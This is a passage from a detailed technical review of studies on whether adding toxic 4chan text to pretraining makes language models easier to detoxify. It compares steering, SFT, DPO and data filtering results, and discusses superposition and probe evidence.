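Strong steering gives the 10% model the lowest toxicity scores in the experiment, 2.63 on ToxiGen and 7.11 on RealToxicityPrompts, but it also raises the loss to 3.23, which increases perplexity from 14 to about 25. The clean model has no result at a similar loss, because its strongest steering setting raised the loss only to 2.88. If its RealToxicityPrompts score kept falling at the same rate, it would reach 7.11 at a steering strength of 15 or 16, with a loss of about 3.06, which is lower than the 10% model's loss at the same score. Extrapolating this far is risky, but one more steering run on the existing clean model would have tested it.

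The number of heads steered could also matter. Li and colleagues steered 30 in every model, whereas the original ITI study tuned the number of heads along with the strength. Wang and colleagues found that going from 36 heads to 72 in Qwen-7B, at a strength of 10, raised toxicity from 0.38 to 0.44 and also raised perplexity. If toxicity can be read from fewer heads in the clean OLMo model, steering 30 may have put that model at a disadvantage, which tuning the number separately for each model would reduce.

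#### Why the advantage is larger on ToxiGen

The likely use of ToxiGen labels is a partial explanation, but it should help both models, and only the 10% model responds better on ToxiGen than on RealToxicityPrompts. Weak steering lowers that model's score by 67% on ToxiGen and 56% on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 12% and 20% for the clean model.

As with detection, the topics of /pol/ could explain the difference. The 10% model may have developed a direction specifically for contempt towards minority groups, which steering with ToxiGen labels would find and suppress. The clean model's direction might correspond more to rude language in general. This difference would help a developer worried about hate speech, but it would come from the topic of the added text as much as from its toxicity. Repeating the ToxiGen test with new directions found from the Jigsaw comments would show how much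 the choice of labels matters.

### Low toxicity and damaged text

Wang and colleagues reduced LLaMA-3-8B's toxicity from 0.48 to 0.01 by steering 72 heads at a strength of 10, but its perplexity rose from 13 to 30. The output's average fluency, which a language model rated from 0 to 2, fell from 1.47 to 0.45. Strong steering similarly brought the 10% OLMo model's toxicity on ToxiGen close to zero and almost doubled its perplexity, so some of the improvement may come from broken text.

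Cross-entropy loss is an incomplete check for this problem. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared prompting, fine-tuning and three kinds of steering, including ITI, on four language models. Some steered models repeated the same phrase over and over. Perplexity failed to detect this because repetitive text is easy to predict, and across their experiments it had no correlation with fluency ratings. The number of different words a model used, divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81 with those ratings.

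Their criticism only partly applies to the 4chan runs. Macocco and colleagues measured perplexity on the models' own text, while Li and colleagues measured loss on human-written web pages, so a model couldn't improve its result by repeating itself. But that loss can't show whether the model's own output is repetitive, and the paper includes no samples of it. The weak-steering results are the most trustworthy, because a rise of only 0.03 in loss makes serious damage unlikely. They are better evidence for the benefit of exposure than the more striking score of 2.63.

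All the steering results for OLMo come from base models. Macocco and colleagues found that steering worked less well on instruction-tuned models than on base models. The difference was large for making models write about a chosen subject and smaller for removing toxicity. Nobody has tested whether the 10% model would keep its advantage if developers fine-tuned it before steering it.

### Fine-tuning the models

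The SFT and DPO runs test whether exposure to toxic text helps with methods that don't depend on finding a direction by hand. For SFT, Li and colleagues trained on Tulu V2, a broad collection of requests and answers, and then on three more datasets of general instructions, web-based questions and programming tasks. For DPO, they used UltraFeedback, which contains answers rated for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. None of these datasets is mainly about toxicity, so the results show how much ordinary post-training detoxifies a model as a side effect.

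| 4chan share | ToxiGen, SFT | RTP, SFT | Loss, SFT | ToxiGen, DPO | RTP, DPO | Loss, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 2.69 | 33.91 | 19.85 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 2.73 | 26.88 | 13.19 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 2.75 | 29.34 | 15.97 | 2.75 |

After SFT, exposure makes very little difference. The best ToxiGen score, at 15% 4chan text, is less than 2 points below the clean model's, and the best RealToxicityPrompts score, at 10%, is just over 2 points below. Li and colleagues give no error bars. If each score is the percentage of 3,000 outputs that count as toxic, sampling alone gives the difference between two models a standard error of a little over 1 point, and variation between training runs would add to that. Still, the SFT scores follow a shallow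 U shape on both tests, which is some evidence of a small real effect.

The weak result may be partly due to the general-purpose data, but targeted data might not help much. Macocco and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless continuations of toxic prompts, and this still removed less toxicity than any of the three steering methods. They used only 455 examples and a light form of fine-tuning, so a larger effort could remove more.

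DPO gives a very different result. It barely reduces the clean model's toxicity, but it lowers the 10% model's RealToxicityPrompts score to 13.02, less than half the clean model's 29.67. On ToxiGen, the 10% model scores 27.45 and the clean model 38.86. The 10% model's loss is 0.02 higher than the clean model's, the same gap as before treatment, so DPO reduced both models' fluency by the same amount. The 5% model also scores lower than the clean model on both toxicity tests, with a marginally lower loss. Outside steering, this is the best support for the claim that exposure makes detoxification easier, and it can't depend on ToxiGen labels because DPO doesn't use them.

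On the 10% model, steering does better on ToxiGen and DPO does better on RealToxicityPrompts when the two are compared at the same loss. At a loss of 2.73, DPO scores 27 on ToxiGen and 13 on RealToxicityPrompts, while interpolating between weak and medium steering gives about 13 and 18. Steering may have an advantage on ToxiGen because its directions came from that dataset. These results fit that explanation but don't prove it.

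General preference data had little effect on the clean model but a large effect on the exposed ones, which is puzzling. A higher starting point would explain why the 10% model's score fell further, but not why the model ended up so much less toxic. The preferred answers in UltraFeedback are probably more polite on average, and a model that already distinguishes polite from abusive writing might learn that preference more easily. But that would also predict a clear benefit from SFT, where the example answers are polite too. Repeating the DPO runs with several seeds would be a sensible first step, since the conclusions depend heavily on them.

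The best share of 4chan text varies slightly with the method and the test. On ToxiGen, it is 10% for steering and 15% for both kinds of fine-tuning, while on RealToxicityPrompts it is 10% for both kinds of fine-tuning. But the fine-tuned models at 10% and 15% differ by less than 0.6 points on either test, so the results support a range of roughly 10% to 15% more strongly than a single best value. Toxicity is higher again at 20% in every case.

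### Which meaning of "easier" the results support

In a lay summary of the study, Li and colleagues explain that toxic text helps a model form clearer representations of toxicity, which makes toxicity easier to control afterwards. They interpret the fine-tuning results as a sign that the benefit may extend beyond steering, and cite an adversarial test in which the strongly steered 10% model again did better than the clean one. Other research makes the link between clear representations and steering plausible. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that steering worked best on concepts that were easy to read linearly from a model's activations, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. But that study compared different concepts, whereas the 4chan experiment compares the same concept in models with different training. Li and colleagues' explanation also fits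 the results for DPO and steering much better than those for SFT.

The published abstract claims more specifically that exposed models achieve a better trade-off between toxicity and general ability. This corresponds to the strictest of the three meanings of "easier to detoxify", lower toxicity for the same loss of language quality. The table compares the 10% model with the clean one in each sense.

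| Treatment | Larger reduction in toxicity? | Lower final toxicity? | Lower toxicity at equal loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes, by 3 points on ToxiGen and 6 on RTP |
| Weak steering | Yes | Yes | Yes on ToxiGen; by a few points on RTP |
| Medium steering | Yes | Yes | Yes on ToxiGen; no clear difference on RTP |
| Strong steering | Yes | Yes | Unknown, because the clean model has no result at this loss |
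| SFT | Yes | Slightly | Unclear, because the 10% model's loss is 0.03 higher |
| DPO | Yes | Yes | Very probably, with a difference in loss of only 0.02 |

A larger reduction in toxicity is the weakest evidence that toxic pretraining data makes a model easier to detoxify. SFT lowers the 10% model's RealToxicityPrompts score by 20 points and the clean model's by only 3, but their final scores are about 2 points apart. Most of the 10% model's reduction just removes toxicity that the 4chan posts had added. The extra 0.03 of loss also matters, because weak steering lowered the clean base model's score by 6 points with the same increase in loss.

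Developers can choose the detoxification method as well as the training corpus, so it also makes sense to compare the models using the best method for each. If a developer accepts a loss of up to 2.73, medium steering is the best of the four methods for the clean model on both tests, with 28.31 on ToxiGen and 20.41 on RealToxicityPrompts. DPO brings the 10% model to 27.45 and 13.02. Exposure to toxic text therefore gives a clear advantage on RealToxicityPrompts at this loss, but the advantage depends on DPO, because with steering alone the estimated gap is less than 3 points.

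## Why exposure might help: the toy model and the probes

Li and colleagues explain their results by how a language model stores concepts. A model represents far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so many concepts have to share directions, which is called superposition. If toxic text is rare in the training data, the direction for toxicity may overlap heavily with those of other concepts, and steering away from it would disturb them too. With more toxic text, the model should learn a more separate direction for toxicity, which developers could then suppress with less damage to other concepts.

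Sharing costs a model little when concepts are rare, because rare concepts seldom appear together. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, rare features can therefore share a neighbourhood, while frequent or important ones tend to get cleaner directions. (A feature is any property of the text that the model represents.)

### Entanglement and its side effects

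A two-dimensional toy model shows how steering away from toxicity can also suppress a related concept. Suppose toxicity points along (1, 0) and medicine along (0.8, 0.6), both with length 1. An activation's reading for a concept, which measures how strongly it expresses that concept, is its dot product with the concept's direction (the sum of the products of matching coordinates). Steering 5 units away from toxicity adds (−5, 0) to the activation. This lowers the toxicity reading by 5 and the medicine reading by 5 × 0.8 = 4, so it affects medical text almost as much as abuse. If medicine pointed along (0.2, 0.98) instead, the same push would lower its reading by only 1.

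Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are feature directions of length 1, so their dot product equals their cosine similarity. Toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8 in the first example and 0.2 in the second. The formula takes the absolute value because when two concepts have opposite directions, pushing one down pushes the other up. It includes only the largest overlap, so it would not reflect the combined damage from many small ones.

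Some overlap is useful to the model. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which concepts share dimensions because they are related. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found structural interference in small networks they trained to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. Words that often occurred together got overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" helped the network recover "Christmas".

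This complicates the case for adding 4chan text. Posts on /pol/ often name the groups they abuse, so training on them could bring the directions for toxicity and for those groups closer together, while separating toxicity from unrelated subjects.

### How much overlap geometry forces

When N features share M dimensions and N is larger than M, some overlap is unavoidable. The largest entanglement among them has a minimum, known as the Welch bound:

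max Eᵢ ≥ √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

The bound follows from the fact that the squared dot products of N unit directions in M dimensions, taken over all N² ordered pairs, sum to at least N²/M. Each direction's product with itself is 1, so these products contribute N to the sum. The average squared overlap across the N(N − 1) pairs of different directions is therefore at least (N − M) / ((N − 1)M), and the largest can't be smaller than the average. The square root of this value is the bound on the largest overlap. For three features in two dimensions it is 0.5, which the model reaches by spacing them evenly.

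Li and colleagues used 12 features and four dimensions in their toy experiment. The squared dot products between the feature vectors, including each vector with itself, add up to at least 144/4 = 36. Subtracting the 12 self-products, which equal 1 each, leaves at least 24 across 132 pairs. That is about 0.18 per pair, and its square root is 0.43. The average entanglement of the 12 features is also at least 0.43.

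A single feature can be less entangled than this if the others become more entangled. If one of the 12 had a dimension to itself, the other 11 would have to share three, and their minimum entanglement would rise to 0.52. The theory therefore predicts a less entangled direction for toxicity, but not less entanglement across the model as a whole.

The bound requires far less overlap in OLMo than in the toy model. In M dimensions, it never exceeds 1/√M, however many features there are. That limit is 0.5 in the toy model's four dimensions, 0.125 in one of the OLMo model's attention heads (64 dimensions, according to Li and colleagues) and 0.03 in its full width of 1,024. If toxicity does overlap strongly with another concept in OLMo, the likelier cause is therefore what the model learned from its data.

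### The toy experiment

Li and colleagues generated artificial text with three cyclic Markov chains, each a rule for which of four tokens comes next. One chain might repeat A, B, C, D, while another repeats A, C, B, D. A sequence can start at any of the four tokens, so the three chains produce 12 distinct sequences, and each counts as a feature.

The researchers reduced one chain's data to various percentages of the amount from the others. They trained a small transformer, the standard design for language models, ten times on each mixture, using different random seeds. The model had four layers and a four-dimensional residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to.

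Features from the under-sampled chain were more entangled than the others. As that chain's data grew, their entanglement fell sharply and approached the average for the well-sampled features, about 0.8. Entanglement can't exceed 1, so the total drop was at most about 0.2. Even the well-sampled features overlapped almost twice as much as the bound requires.

The method leaves some doubt about what the numbers measure. Li and colleagues count 12 features, but they also describe averaging the probe directions over the four tokens, which seems to leave one direction per chain. If so, the three directions would fit into four dimensions without overlapping, and the minimum would be 0, not 0.43. The drop in entanglement would still be real, but lack of room couldn't explain it.

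The experiment supports the first step of the argument, that a model represents a pattern more distinctly when it sees the pattern more often. It doesn't test the second step, that lower entanglement means less damage from steering, because nobody steered the toy model. It also doesn't explain why toxicity after steering rises again beyond 10% 4chan text, since entanglement in the toy model levels off as data grow.

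### Probes on the OLMo models

The evidence about entanglement in the OLMo models is indirect and comes from probes that Li and colleagues trained on attention heads with ToxiGen statements. The probes' average accuracy was higher for the model trained with 25% 4chan text than for the clean model (p = 0.0002). The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.67 to 1.18, presumably in percentage points, since a proportion can't rise by more than 1.

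The average gain of about one point is small, but the 25% model also had more high-accuracy heads, which are the ones steering targets. The test probably treated the heads as separate observations, even though heads in the same model share their training. If so, the p-value is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test can't show how much accuracy would vary between training runs.

#### The nearest words

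A second test used the layer probes trained on Jigsaw's comments. For each model, Li and colleagues took the direction from the most accurate probe and listed the 50 tokens whose output vectors lay closest to it. (A model picks its next token by comparing its final activation with these vectors.) They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the clean model and 11 for the 25% model.

Both lists are mostly noise. The clean model's list includes "fool", "hate" and two ethnic slurs, but also "gnu" and "WorldCat". The other list includes "stupid", "mock" and "worst", but also "nearby" and "corrected". A difference of five tokens between two models is weak evidence, especially when the count depends on which words a reader considers toxic.

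The second list also contains "Jew" and "Jews", and the first contains "Gay". These words name groups and are not abusive in themselves, so their closeness to the toxicity direction is a sign of the entanglement that exposure should reduce. Steering away from such a direction could lower a model's ToxiGen score by making it less likely to mention Jewish people at all.

A model of similar size, trained without added 4chan text, did much better on a similar test. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a toxicity probe on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and a width of 1,024, the same dimensions that Li and colleagues give for their OLMo. The six tokens closest to the probe vector were nearly all obscenities.

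The comparison is loose, since Lee and colleagues list only those six and averaged activations over each whole comment. But GPT-2's web text had not gone through C4's word filter, so the clean OLMo model's poor toxicity direction may come from that filter or from its short training. If so, ordinary unfiltered web pages might help as much as 4chan.

### Why a readable concept may still be hard to steer

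Li and colleagues compared probes only at 0% and 25% 4chan text, but steering works best at 10%. Probe accuracy may keep rising with exposure, as the models' own yes-or-no detection of toxicity does. If so, it can't explain why steering gets worse beyond 10%. Probing the other four mixtures would show whether accuracy also peaks at 10%.

Probe accuracy also doesn't measure entanglement. In the two-dimensional example, a probe along (0.6, −0.8) is at right angles to the medicine direction, so medical content doesn't affect its output. It could classify every text correctly even though toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8.

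Real models show a similar gap between reading information from activations and using it to steer. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors by language models, compared two methods of finding a direction. The methods classified cases about equally well, with accuracies of 51.2% and 51.5%, but their directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.23 to 0.54. Classification accuracy therefore didn't identify a unique direction to steer along.

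*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports that a trained probe was over 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering the early layers had no effect. The useful predictor was whether a concept already lined up with the model's output vocabulary. By that standard, the lists of nearest words are more relevant to steering than the accuracy of the heads, although the result from the lists is less certain.

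The loss figures also pose a problem for the entanglement explanation. If toxicity had a cleaner direction in the 10% model, equally strong steering should raise that model's loss less than the clean model's. Medium steering instead raised it about twice as much. The explanation could still be right if the scaling made the steering stronger in the 10% model. Reporting the actual size of each steering vector after scaling would show whether it did.

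#### A rival explanation

Exposure might help researchers find the right direction, even if that direction overlaps with others as much as before. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for properties of activations that predict steerability, across six models and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

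SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

The ratio's numerator is the squared distance between the average activations of the two classes, for example toxic and non-toxic text. Its denominator adds up how widely each class varies around its own average. The ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability.

To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai simulated superposition with features whose true directions they knew. The ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the estimated direction matched the true one, but at −0.01 with the largest overlap between features. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that, across 36 datasets, steering worked best where the individual pairs of examples agreed on the direction.

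Training on 4chan could increase the distance between toxic and harmless activations, which would make the estimated direction more accurate. This would explain the steering results even if entanglement didn't fall. But it can't explain why DPO also worked better on the exposed models, because DPO doesn't use an estimated direction.

The simulation doesn't refute the entanglement theory either. It measured the largest overlap between any two features, which might not include the feature being steered. In the real models, Bhattarai and Alhanai measured how far steering shifted a choice between two answers. They did not measure how much steering reduced fluency, which entanglement should affect most.

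Both explanations could be tested on the existing OLMo models. Researchers would find directions for toxicity and for a fixed list of other concepts, including the groups in ToxiGen, then compare the overlaps and the signal-to-noise ratios across all six mixtures. A useful explanation should let them predict, without looking at the steering results, that 10% is the best share of toxic text.

### Frequency and linear representations

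The strongest independent support for the first step of the argument comes from a study of factual knowledge. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied about two dozen relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. They counted how often the paired names appeared together in the training data of two OLMo models and GPT-J. They also tested whether a linear map could replace the model's computation from one name to the other, and whether editing an activation with that map would change the model's answer as intended.

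The edits succeeded more often when the names in a relation had appeared together more often, with a correlation of 0.82. They worked almost perfectly once the number of joint appearances reached a threshold, which averaged about 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. It made no difference when in training the model reached that threshold.

A model can answer correctly about a relation that researchers can't easily edit. For example, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for a star 84% of the time, but edits succeeded only 44% of the time. The names of stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average in the pretraining data. The clean OLMo model might likewise recognise some toxicity but be hard to steer.

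The thresholds also raise a problem for this analogy. The clean model's 20 billion tokens amount to roughly 45 million web pages. If even one page in a thousand contains abuse, its training data included about 45,000 examples, over ten times the threshold for OLMo-1B. Toxicity in general may therefore have been common enough in the clean data, although the particular slurs that C4's filter removes would not be. But a broad concept like toxicity may need many more examples than a single kind of fact. Merullo and colleagues left such concepts for later work. Their evidence is also correlational, whereas Li and colleagues controlled the training data.

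If the number of toxic examples matters more than their share of the corpus, longer training could also reduce the benefit of adding 4chan data. The official OLMo 1B was trained for much longer, so its training data would have included far more abusive text, even at a low rate.

#### When steering starts to work

Steerability can appear late in training. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes attempts to steer successive checkpoints of CrystalCoder towards anger. Steering had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, then improved sharply. Well before that point, the model could already express anger when prompted. Anger and fear became steerable earlier than sadness, surprise and disgust, and each concept became easier to separate linearly as training went on.

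These results fit the idea that a model can produce toxic text before anyone can steer it away from it. They also suggest that 4chan text might only speed up a change that the clean model would undergo later. Li and colleagues' runs were too short to show whether the advantage would last or the clean model would catch up. Repeating the comparison at several points in a longer run could show which is true.

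Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested timing directly in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on safe text, then introduced refusals, rewritten harmful passages and harmful text with warning tags at different points. The earlier they introduced this material, the better probes could separate safe from harmful text. Early introduction also worked best when the model used the tags to discard risky continuations as it wrote. With ordinary sampling, however, the safest base models were those first given the material after 20% or 60% of training, so clearer separation did not always come with better control.

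### What DPO leaves in place

Part of the motivation for adding toxic text was a finding that DPO can make a model less toxic while barely changing the vectors that promote abusive words. Lee and colleagues applied DPO to GPT-2 medium with 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, which cut its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights hardly changed, and the vectors kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original values. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to an offset that kept activations away from the regions that trigger those vectors. A small further change to the weights restored the toxic behaviour.

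Li and colleagues reasoned that if post-training can't remove a model's knowledge of toxicity, developers might as well strengthen it so that the model can better recognise what to avoid. Later work by Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, supports the link between DPO and a toxicity direction, but found that toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect in four models. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons in the same type of layer. By shifting activations directly, according to how each neuron lined up with a toxicity probe, the researchers matched or beat DPO at reducing toxicity, with a small loss on one of two measures of language quality.

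If DPO works largely by moving activations along a toxicity direction, then a clearer direction could help both DPO and steering. This is the best available explanation for the low toxicity of the exposed OLMo models after DPO. But it is incomplete, because both studies of DPO's mechanism used pairs that contrasted toxic with non-toxic text, while Li and colleagues used general preference data.

The same finding counts against adding toxic text. If DPO only bypasses the parts of a model that produce abuse, a model trained on 4chan probably has more of those parts left for someone to reactivate.

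## Runs that remove flagged text

If toxic text makes a model easier to detoxify, removing it from the corpus should make the model harder to detoxify. Several groups have trained models on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same corpus, and some then gave both models the same treatment. Their results conflict. In the earliest study, the filtered models were less toxic than the unfiltered one, but in a later study, the model trained only on the safest text complied with more harmful requests.

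### Detoxifying models trained on filtered C4

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* contains the most direct test, though Welbl and colleagues didn't design it as one. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4 and three more on filtered versions of C4, each excluding documents that Perspective scored above a different cutoff (0.2, 0.1 or 0.05). All four models trained for the same number of steps with the same batch size, so they processed the same amount of text, though the filtered datasets were smaller. This avoids a confounder in the 4chan runs, where the models with more toxic text also trained for longer.

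The researchers then applied two methods that work while the model is writing:

- **Steering.** They used plug-and-play language models (PPLM), a method that shifts the model's activations until a linear probe predicts less toxicity, while keeping the predictions for the next token close to the original ones.
- **Output filtering.** The model writes up to four continuations, and a separate classifier scores each one. The system returns the first continuation that scores below 0.01, or the least toxic of the four if none does.

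The table shows the percentage of RealToxicityPrompts prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5. A dash means the study has no such run.

| Later method | Prompts | Unfiltered C4 | Filtered at 0.2 | Filtered at 0.1 | Filtered at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | toxic | 87 | 63 | 56 | 41 |
| None | non-toxic | 44 | 28 | 20 | 17 |
| Steering | toxic | 76 | – | – | 37 |
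| Steering | non-toxic | 25 | – | – | 9 |
| Output filtering | toxic | 31 | 16 | 13 | 8 |
| Output filtering | non-toxic | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | toxic | 23 | – | – | 8 |
| Both | non-toxic | 3 | – | – | 1 |

After the same later treatment, the models trained on filtered data were less toxic than the unfiltered one in every comparison but one. When the models wrote without a prompt and the researchers filtered the output, all four tied at 1%.

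Steering lowered the toxic share by more percentage points in the unfiltered model, but that model was more toxic to begin with. The relative reductions were similar. On non-toxic prompts, steering cut the toxic share by 43% for the unfiltered model and 47% for the most strictly filtered one. On toxic prompts, the reductions were 13% and 10%. These results show no difference as large as the one Li and colleagues found between their models on ToxiGen.

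Filtering did weaken the models' representation of toxicity, as Li and colleagues' theory predicts. The steering probe's F1 score, which combines the share of toxic texts it finds with the share of its toxic labels that are correct, was 0.78 on the unfiltered model and 0.73 on the most strictly filtered one. The drop is small for a model trained on almost no openly abusive documents, and it didn't cancel out the benefit of starting out less toxic.

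Output filtering is a weaker test of the theory because the filter's classifier doesn't use the model's internal representations. Filtering succeeds if at least one of the model's four continuations is acceptable. A model that rarely writes abuse will nearly always meet that condition, however poorly it represents toxicity.

#### A narrow range of toxic text

C4 had already gone through its word filter, so little openly toxic text was left to remove. Only 0.6% of its documents score 0.5 or higher for toxicity, compared with 4.3% of GPT-2's training documents. Even the mildest of the three filters removes all of these from C4, so none of the filtered corpora contains any toxic documents by the usual threshold.

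Even so, stricter filters kept reducing toxic output. On non-toxic prompts, the toxic share fell from 28% with the mildest filter to 17% with the strictest. This is probably because Perspective scored whole documents. A long page with one insult in its comments could get a low overall score, and the model could still learn to write insults from it.

### What filtering costs

The strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents and reduced the model's general ability. The filtered model's loss on Wikipedia articles was 3.14, compared with 2.87 for the unfiltered model, so its perplexity was about 31% higher. Welbl and colleagues also trained an unfiltered model that was 70% smaller, with 417 million parameters, and its loss was only slightly worse than the filtered model's, at 3.19. The strictest filter also lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from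 50.1% to 34.9%.

The mildest filter raised loss much less, from 2.87 to 2.93 on Wikipedia and from 2.30 to 2.33 on the C4 documents least likely to be toxic. After output filtering, the toxic share on toxic prompts was 16% instead of 31%. A developer would probably accept the higher loss for this reduction in toxicity, but the results don't show which model is less toxic at equal loss. The researchers could also have detoxified the unfiltered model more aggressively, for example by letting it write more than four continuations, but they didn't measure how much that would have reduced the difference.

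Loss is also a poor measure of the damage from output filtering, as Welbl and colleagues prove. Suppose a filter lets any given text through with a probability of at least ε. The filtered system then produces that text with at least ε times its original probability, so the loss per token on a text of n tokens can rise by at most

−(ln ε) / n

If a filter lets through one in a hundred texts and each text is 100 tokens long, the loss per token can change by at most 0.046. A filter could therefore block 99% of what a model writes about women and barely change the loss on such text.

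Filtering the training data raised the loss more on text about female actors than on text about male actors, and more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in white-aligned English. African-American English made up only 0.07% of C4's documents to begin with.

#### Human ratings

Human ratings suggest that filtering made the models less toxic. This check matters because Perspective both filtered the corpus and scored the output, so the filtered models might only have learned to avoid text that Perspective scores as toxic. At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per model, and the average human score fell along with Perspective's. In a separate test with tweets as prompts, filtering at 0.05 lowered human raters' average toxicity score from 0.11 to 0.02 for African-American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for white-aligned English, on a scale from 0 to 1.

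The ratings also show that Perspective overestimates how much toxicity remains after strong detoxification. Most of the continuations it still rated very likely toxic were false alarms. Of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". This error makes strongly detoxified models look worse, so it can't explain why the filtered models did better.

#### A filter that removes less

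A filter can reduce toxicity without discarding most of the corpus. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) wrote short statements typical of racist and nationalist rhetoric and used a language model to calculate how likely each one was to follow a given web page. They removed the pages with the highest likelihoods. This took out only another 3.7% of the text after a word list had removed slurs and explicit content.

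Ngo and colleagues found that models with 355 million parameters were less toxic whether they trained on the remaining text from the start or switched to it for 30,000 more steps after training on the word-filtered corpus. They didn't apply the same detoxification method to filtered and unfiltered models, so their results don't show which kind is easier to detoxify.

### Toxicity filters and quality filters

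Developers also filter for quality, usually by keeping pages that resemble books, Wikipedia or other edited text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* tested both kinds of filter on models with 1.5 billion parameters, using a version of C4 without the word filter. Here too, every model received the same amount of training, about 185 billion tokens (88,064 steps on batches of 4,096 sequences of up to 512 tokens).

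The table shows each model's toxic output on RealToxicityPrompts, measured as in the previous table, and how well it detects toxicity on ToxiGen and DynaHate. DynaHate includes hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. The detection score is the percentage chance that a model rates a random toxic text as more toxic than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50.

| Training text | Data kept | Toxic output, non-toxic prompts | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Detection, ToxiGen | Detection, DynaHate |
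|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic documents removed | 92% | 49.6 | 87.8 | 91.4 | 85.7 |
| Unfiltered | 100% | 41.8 | 84.6 | 91.1 | 84.2 |
| Toxicity filter at 0.7 | 86% | 34.8 | 71.3 | 90.5 | 82.8 |
| Toxicity filter at 0.5 | 76% | 30.0 | 65.2 | 90.5 | 81.9 |
| Toxicity filter at 0.3 | 61% | 19.8 | 55.0 | 90.2 | 75.6 |
| Unfiltered, quality experiment | 100% | 41.8 | 84.1 | 91.0 | 83.5 |
| Quality filter at 0.9 | 73% | 44.8 | 85.2 | 91.2 | 85.9 |

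Averaged over all the tests, the toxicity filter with a threshold of 0.3 reduced toxic generation by 52% and performance at detecting toxicity by 5%. Filtering the Pile, a more varied corpus, at the same threshold reduced them by 31% and 3%. Removing the least toxic documents instead raised toxic generation by 16% and detection performance by 1.4%.

With the quality filter at 0.9, toxic generation rose by 11% on average and detection improved by 1.2%. (A caption in the paper describes detection as falling, but the numbers and the main text show that it rose.) Longpre and colleagues found that documents with high toxicity scores tended to be of higher quality. Books are one reason, since they are well edited but often contain strong language and sex. This link between toxicity and quality can't fully explain the increase in toxic generation, because removing the highest-quality text also raised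 it, by 10%.

The toxicity filter at 0.5 and the quality filter at 0.9 each discarded about a quarter of the corpus, but the toxicity filter made the model much less toxic, while the quality filter made it slightly more toxic. Removing a quarter of the text therefore doesn't reduce toxicity by itself, and the effect depends on which text the filter removes.

The two unfiltered rows give a rough idea of the noise. Both describe C4 without either filter, but their detection scores differ by 0.7 points on DynaHate and by as much as 1.9 points on a dataset not shown. Quality filtering improved detection by not much more than that, while toxicity filtering reduced toxic output by many times that amount.

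#### Detection after fine-tuning

Longpre and colleagues didn't detoxify any of these models afterwards, so the results show how filtering affects a base model but not how easy the model is to detoxify. Their detection scores do reflect some later training, because they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples from a dataset before testing it on that dataset. Li and colleagues instead gave their models four examples in the prompt.

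After fine-tuning, even the strictest toxicity filter lowered the ToxiGen score by less than one point. Fine-tuning on ordinary labelled data, which is much easier to control than billions of tokens of 4chan, may therefore restore most of a filtered model's lost ability to recognise toxic text. But the DynaHate score fell by almost nine points, so this doesn't work for every kind of hate speech. Exposure to toxic text during pretraining seems to matter more when the test examples are deliberately hard to classify.

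Filtering for toxicity also slightly reduced general ability. Scores on question-answering tasks unrelated to toxicity fell by 2.7% on average with the filter at 0.3, and rose by 1.7% when the researchers removed the least toxic documents instead. This fits Li and colleagues' suggestion that some toxic text adds useful variety, though Longpre and colleagues point out that the drop may come from having less text.

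### Filtering before safety tuning

Among removal studies, Maini and colleagues provide the best evidence that exposure to flagged text helps. Their classifier rates web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and covers risks such as fraud, malware and self-harm as well as abusive language. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on five versions of a corpus: the raw text, only the pages rated 0, and three versions that added material based on the unsafe pages.

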